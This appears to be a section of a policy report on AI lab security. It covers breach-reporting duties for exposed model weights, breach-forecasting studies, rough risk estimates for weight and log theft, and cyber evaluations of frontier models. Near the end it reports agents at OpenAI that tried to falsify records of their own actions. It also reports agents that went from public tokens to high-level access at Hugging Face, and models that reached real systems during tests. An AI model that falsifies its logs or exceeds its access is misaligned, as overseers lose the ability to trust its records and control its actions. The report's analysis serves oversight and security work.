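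AI companies have asked for federal rules too. Anthropic (2026) proposed that critical safety incidents should include any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights, even if nobody is hurt. This would close the largest gap in California's law but would still not cover an exposed checkpoint that nobody is known to have copied. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to require developers, and the companies that host their models, to secure the systems they control.

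Older privacy law can protect logs more than it protects model weights. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must tell the regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A breach can involve altered or lost data as well as leaked data. An exposed database of users' chats could lead to a report in Europe when an exposed checkpoint would not. The regulation wouldn't cover monitor alerts that contain no personal data.

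### A checkpoint in an open bucket

Suppose a lab discovers a checkpoint of its newest model in a bucket that has been public for 40 days. The access log shows no outside download in the last 14 days, but there is no record for the first 26. The lab closes the bucket and has to decide whom to tell.

- **European AI Office:** Probably nobody has to report yet, because the lab has no evidence that anyone took the weights. If it came to believe that someone had, the five-day deadline would apply. The exposure might also oblige the lab to update the safety report it has filed on the model.
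- **California:** The lab doesn't have to report the exposure to the state. If it had promised in its framework to keep weights only in approved locations, the attorney general could seek a fine, but would first have to learn what had happened.
- **New York:** The law doesn't apply until January 2027. After that, the answer would probably be the same as in California.
- **Federal government:** None of the three proposals is in force, so the lab has no duty under them.

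A publicly traded lab might have to tell investors about an exposure. US securities rules require companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The Securities and Exchange Commission has said that an accidental exposure can count as an incident even without confirmed malicious activity. The lab would still have to judge whether the exposure of one checkpoint was important enough to investors to be material.

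The companies' own policies leave them a lot of discretion over whether to disclose a cloud misconfiguration. At Anthropic, an employee could report it anonymously as a breach of policy. If the company confirmed the breach and found a material safety risk, it would have to tell its board but could choose whether to tell the public. Anthropic also issues risk reports every three to six months, and a later report should include any noteworthy departure from the security described in the last one. OpenAI would check its legal duties and consider whether to tell anyone else. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if it judges that a model with critical capabilities poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

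Labs sometimes disclose more than they have to. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. But a lab that discovers it has left one of its own cloud storage buckets open to the public has less reason to disclose it.

Suppose a copy of the checkpoint appears online a month later. The lab would have to tell the European AI Office within five days. It would still not have to report the theft to California unless someone had died or been injured as a result.

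The lab benefits from the missing 26 days of logs. With a complete record, it might have found a download on day three, which it would have had to report in Europe. Regulators could remove this advantage by requiring a report whenever a lab can't show that nobody copied the weights. Labs would then report some harmless exposures, but they would also have a strong reason to keep their access logs.

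## Does the general breach record predict the risk to AI labs?

The general breach record is a fair guide to how often AI labs will make ordinary security mistakes, but a poor one to how often someone will steal their model weights. Researchers can predict fairly well which ordinary organisations are likely to have an incident. Their predictions are less accurate for a different kind of victim, and few organisations in the breach databases resemble a frontier lab. The record is more useful for oversight data, because labs probably keep much of that data in the same kinds of database that other companies use for logs.

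### Forecasting breaches from outside

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015) tried to forecast an organisation's breaches from what anyone can measure over the internet. Five of their 258 measurements were signs of poor management, such as website certificates that browsers don't trust and mail servers that forward messages for strangers. Nearly all the others described spam, phishing and scanning from the organisation's own addresses, which suggests that criminals already control some of its computers.

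They matched these measurements to more than 1,000 incident reports from August 2013 to December 2014. They trained a machine-learning program on the earlier incidents and tested it on the later ones, so the test was a real forecast. The program flagged 90 percent of the organisations that went on to have an incident and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others. It did about as well when the forecast covered a year instead of a month.

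Because recorded victims are so rare, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent means that nearly all flagged networks would not be recorded victims. Liu and colleagues divided the internet into about 2.9 million networks by owner. If 1,000 of those had a recorded incident, the program would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag about 290,000, so only one flagged network in 323 would be a recorded victim. That is nine times the rate among all networks, which could help an insurer with thousands of customers, but a single lab would learn very little from it about its own risk over the next year. Some of the false alarms may also be real victims that never reported anything.

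When the program used all the groups of measurements, the signs of poor management improved its forecast more than any other group did, but on their own they gave the worst forecast. The best forecast from a single group came from measurements of how malicious activity rose and fell over time, which partly reflects how quickly an organisation cleans up. Liu and colleagues suggest that people and procedures change more slowly than threats do. If that is true of labs, an alert that staff wrongly dismissed, as happened at Microsoft and OpenAI, may be a worse sign than the original mistake.

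Few of the incidents resembled the theft of a model. In the largest of the three databases, 368 were attacks on web applications and 16 were cyber espionage. Liu and colleagues also left out deliberate misuse by insiders, which is probably how Meta's and Mistral's weights leaked. They say their method isn't aimed at highly targeted political attacks such as the 2014 breach of Sony Pictures. The method would still have flagged Sony and three of the year's other four biggest breaches, but five famous cases are too few to show that it works on such attacks.

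Cloud hosting causes another difficulty. When a victim rented space from a hosting company, Liu and colleagues usually couldn't separate its addresses from those of other customers, so they measured the host's whole network. A forecast for an AI lab that rents its machines could likewise mostly describe the host's other customers.

### Later tests

*Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) used 3.2 billion measurements of nearly 37,000 organisations that the security-ratings company BitSight collected in 2015. It looked at badly configured encryption, file sharing, and risky services open to the internet, including databases. Organisations with more of these tended to have more machines in botnets, which are groups of computers that criminals control remotely.

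They think the wrong settings and the infections both come from weak security management in general, and don't claim that the settings caused the infections. If they're right, an open database would be a useful warning sign even if no outsider ever used it. But they measured botnet infections rather than breaches, and the strength of the links varied between types of organisation.

Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025) provide the most direct evidence on whether predictions transfer. In *Scoring the Unscorables*, they predicted incidents from the software that an organisation's website uses. They trained one program on victims of many kinds of cyberattack and another on ransomware victims (organisations whose attackers demanded money), then tested each program on both groups. The score is the chance that a program rates a random victim as riskier than a random non-victim, so guessing would score 50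 percent.

| Program learned from | Score on general victims | Score on ransomware victims |
|---|---|---|
| General victims | 92.3% | 79.3% |
| Ransomware victims | 84.9% | 86.7% |

Each program was less accurate on the group it wasn't trained on. Time mattered much less, since the ransomware program stayed as accurate on victims from the first seven months of 2024, after its training data ended. An AI lab probably differs from both groups more than they differ from each other, so accuracy may well drop further for labs.

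Even the good scores may partly reflect who gets into a breach database. A program given only an organisation's industry scored 90.7 percent on the general victims, many of which were in education. Companies in the information sector were more common among the non-victims, so a program like this might rate an AI lab as fairly safe for reasons unrelated to its model weights. Sarabi and colleagues tried to exclude websites that didn't belong to real organisations, but accept that the program may partly separate large firms from small ones. They also avoid the word "forecast", because they examined most websites after the incidents.

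Their general victims had suffered malware, hacking or social engineering. The researchers left out the staff errors that the source database also records, so their result doesn't show how well anyone can predict an accidental exposure.

*Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) reports good results in predicting whether an organisation has an incident, but not how many it has. It also reports little evidence that different types of incident tend to occur in the same organisation. That fits poorly with the idea of a general weakness in security management, though the two studies measured different things. If the same is true of labs, a history of leaked keys would be weak evidence about the chance of another kind of loss.

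Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK* that simple statistical relationships in this field can give spurious results. For example, a bank under constant attack may spend far more on security than a bakery and still have more incidents, which would make its security look harmful. Comparing frontier labs with ordinary companies could mislead in the same way.

### Why the record might apply to labs

AI labs use the same cloud services as everyone else, so they face the same settings and unsafe defaults. They also handle many keys, and Wiz found verified leaks at about two-thirds of the leading AI companies it examined. Their known mistakes are familiar, such as a database without a password and a sharing link that gave access to too much.

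Labs also change their systems quickly. OpenAI attributes accidental security gaps to human error, to several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, and to changes in systems that don't at first seem relevant to security. Banks and shops make these mistakes too, but a lab that starts new experiments every day probably has more chances to make them, and its skilled engineers would have to be much more careful than average to compensate.

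### Why it might not

Few of a lab's storage buckets hold weights. If a lab kept weights in 10 of its 5,000 buckets (invented figures), a mistake in a random bucket would have a 0.2 percent chance of exposing a model. This argument is strong as long as the lab knows where all copies of the weights are, but OpenAI's overlooked checkpoint shows that a lab may not know.

The size of the files is a weaker argument, because a lab's egress limits don't slow a download from a public bucket. Special controls, such as two-person approval, probably make weight stores safer than a lab's other systems, but outsiders have little way to check how much safer.

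States have other ways to get in, including zero-days and recruited staff. These routes affect misconfiguration's share of thefts more than the number of thefts it causes. Suppose an ordinary company can expect one loss through misconfiguration for every three by other routes. If a lab can expect the same number through misconfiguration but ten times as many by other routes, misconfiguration's share falls from 25 to about 3 percent. A lab therefore can't treat the 21 or 29 percent in Google's cloud data as the share of weight thefts that better settings would prevent, nor can it conclude from a small share that its settings are safe.

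Most known exposures at AI companies were in peripheral systems, such as a website, a software package or a store of customers' chats. This may be because weights are better protected, or because outsiders mostly see public-facing systems. But outsiders could also see secret weights in a public storage bucket, and a security company that found them would have good reason to report it publicly. The lack of such reports is some evidence that exposures of weights are rare or brief, though a thief who found one would have kept quiet.

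The general breach record can help estimate how often AI labs make mistakes, which is where the arguments for applying it to labs are strongest. The arguments against applying it are strongest on what those mistakes expose and who exploits them, so answering those questions requires evidence from labs.

### What an absence of known thefts can rule out

Suppose that eight labs have each held valuable weights for four years and that no theft from any of them is known. Both numbers are assumptions. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut for records with no events, divides three by the number of lab-years, in this case 32. This gives an upper bound of about 9 percent a year for each lab.

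At a rate of 9 percent per lab-year, the labs would suffer about three thefts on average in 32 lab-years, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 5 percent. A higher rate would make a record with no thefts even less likely, which is why 9 percent is called a 95 percent upper bound.

The bound depends heavily on how many thefts become public. If only half do, the record is equivalent to 16 lab-years and the bound rises to about 19 percent. If only 5 percent do, which might be closer to the truth for state espionage, the record is equivalent to 1.6 lab-years and rules out almost nothing. Counting the leak of Meta's LLaMA as a theft would also raise the original bound, from 9 to about 15 percent.

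These figures are upper bounds, and the true rate could be 0.1 percent or zero. They cover theft by any route, so they don't show how much of the risk comes from misconfiguration. They also assume that every lab-year carried the same risk. Models have become more valuable and attackers more capable, so few thefts in 2023 would be weak evidence about 2027.

### A chain of four assumptions

A different calculation looks only at weights left open by mistake. It needs four figures, and all four are assumptions:

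- A lab has 0.5 exposures a year, or one every two years.
- Weights are among the exposed files in 2 percent of cases.
- An attacker finds 30 percent of those exposures before the lab closes them.
- The attacker copies the weights in 50 percent of the cases it finds.

The yearly chance of losing weights this way is then 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.0015, or 0.15 percent, which is about one theft in 670 lab-years. If attackers found 90 percent of the exposures instead of 30 percent, the yearly chance would be 0.45 percent.

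| Assumption changed | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| Attackers find 90% of exposures | 0.45% |
| 0.1% of exposures include weights | 0.0075% |
| 10% of exposures include weights | 0.75% |
| A lab has five exposures a year | 1.5% |

The third figure, the share of exposures that attackers find, can't exceed 100 percent, so better attackers can't raise the result much further by increasing it. The share of exposures that include weights matters more, because it could plausibly be anywhere from a tiny fraction of a percent to 10 percent. The public record barely narrows that range. Microsoft's link, Anthropic's two exposures and DeepSeek's log database make four cases, and none is reported to have included secret weights. Even if these were a random sample of exposures, which they aren't, they would be consistent with any share up to 53 percent.

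Multiplying averages also hides the differences between labs. A lab careless enough to leave weights in a public bucket is probably slow to notice, which gives attackers longer to find them, so the true result could be higher than the product of the four averages. The chain also leaves out keys found in exposed files, as well as insiders and espionage. A result of 0.15 percent is therefore compatible with the upper bound of 9 percent, which covers every route.

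### Do AI attackers find more mistakes?

OpenAI's warning that AI agents may find and abuse a single misconfiguration is credible, since its own agents found public tokens and readable keys in July 2026. But the warning doesn't say how often this happens, and one incident can't show how many misconfigurations the agents missed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well models break into a defended network. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of OpenAI's Astra models compromised AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with a security-reviewed design and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, so an attacker could afford to try many targets.

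The test of a hardened network was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The result is strong evidence of what these models can do once they have a foothold, but much weaker evidence of how often they would find a lab's open bucket from outside, which is what the third figure in the chain measures.

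An exposure that contains no weights could still give a capable agent a foothold, and this could matter more than the third figure. Suppose that 10 percent of exposures contain either weights or something that leads to them, such as a password, and that attackers find 90 percent of these. If they then copy the weights in half of those cases, the yearly chance is 2.25 percent, 15 times the original result. These figures are also assumptions, and the 50 percent may be too high when the agent still has to get through a lab's internal defences. But OpenAI's agents used a similar route at Hugging Face, where they went from public tokens to high-level access in two clusters.

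Other tests suggest the models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that involve finding zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent and 17 percent. Neither model solved any in the "Elite" category. An attacker who can't count on finding a new flaw has good reason to look first for a wrong setting or a leaked key.

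Reports of real intrusions also support this. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most cases they got in by basic means, including reused credentials. These intrusions were accidental, but they show which weaknesses capable models tend to use when they have a choice.

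Criminals' use of AI agents grew later in the year. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, published in September, Martin noted that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The NCSC also said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

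The NCSC's finding is good news for a lab that follows good practice everywhere, but a lab with even one forgotten storage bucket isn't doing that. The attackers the NCSC described mostly used cheap open models or illegally resold access. A state agency with a stronger model, targeting a particular lab, might behave differently and might not appear in the NCSC's reports.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, argued earlier in November that AI lets attackers exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at a new scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If he is right, the older breach record understates the danger of a small mistake. Many past exposures, such as the Microsoft link that sat on a public page for years, may have done no harm only because nobody had time to look for them.

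None of this evidence measures the share of exposures that attackers find, so an increase from 30 to 90 percent is a guess, though a plausible one for mistakes that anyone can see from the internet. It assumes that labs don't get faster at closing exposures. If attackers find exposures at a steady rate, that rate would have to be about 6.5 times as high for the share to rise from 30 to 90 percent. A lab could then bring the share back to 30 percent by cutting the typical life of an exposure from 65 days to 10. Labs can use AI to search for their own mistakes, as OpenAI does, but Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

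### Oversight data

The general breach record applies better to oversight data than to weights. A lab can keep its weights in a few places, but its transcripts and tool-call logs come from many systems, and many people need to read them. The files are small enough to copy in seconds. Outsiders have also found similar data stores exposed at AI companies, including DeepSeek's log database.

The same chain gives a much higher result with figures that reflect these differences. Assume again that a lab has 0.5 exposures a year and attackers find 30 percent of them, but that 20 percent of exposures include oversight data and attackers copy it 80 percent of the time. The yearly chance of a theft is then 2.4 percent, which is 16 times the figure for weights. It rises to 7.2 percent if attackers find 90 percent of exposures. The 2.4 percent figure would be too high for monitor alerts and evaluation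 results if a lab keeps them on an internal network, and the known exposures mostly involved customers' chats.

The breach record is much less useful for predicting whether logs will be altered. The attackers in it are people, while a lab also has to worry about the agents it is monitoring. At OpenAI, outside investigators found agents that had tried to falsify records of their own actions. A forecast based on past break-ins can't include that risk, because the agent already has access to the system.

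The general breach record doesn't help predict the risk that logs will never be made. This fault can do harm without an outsider finding or copying anything, so a count of breaches wouldn't include it. Microsoft's lost security logs in 2024 are an example. A lab could go ten years without a breach and still have no record of what some of its agents did.
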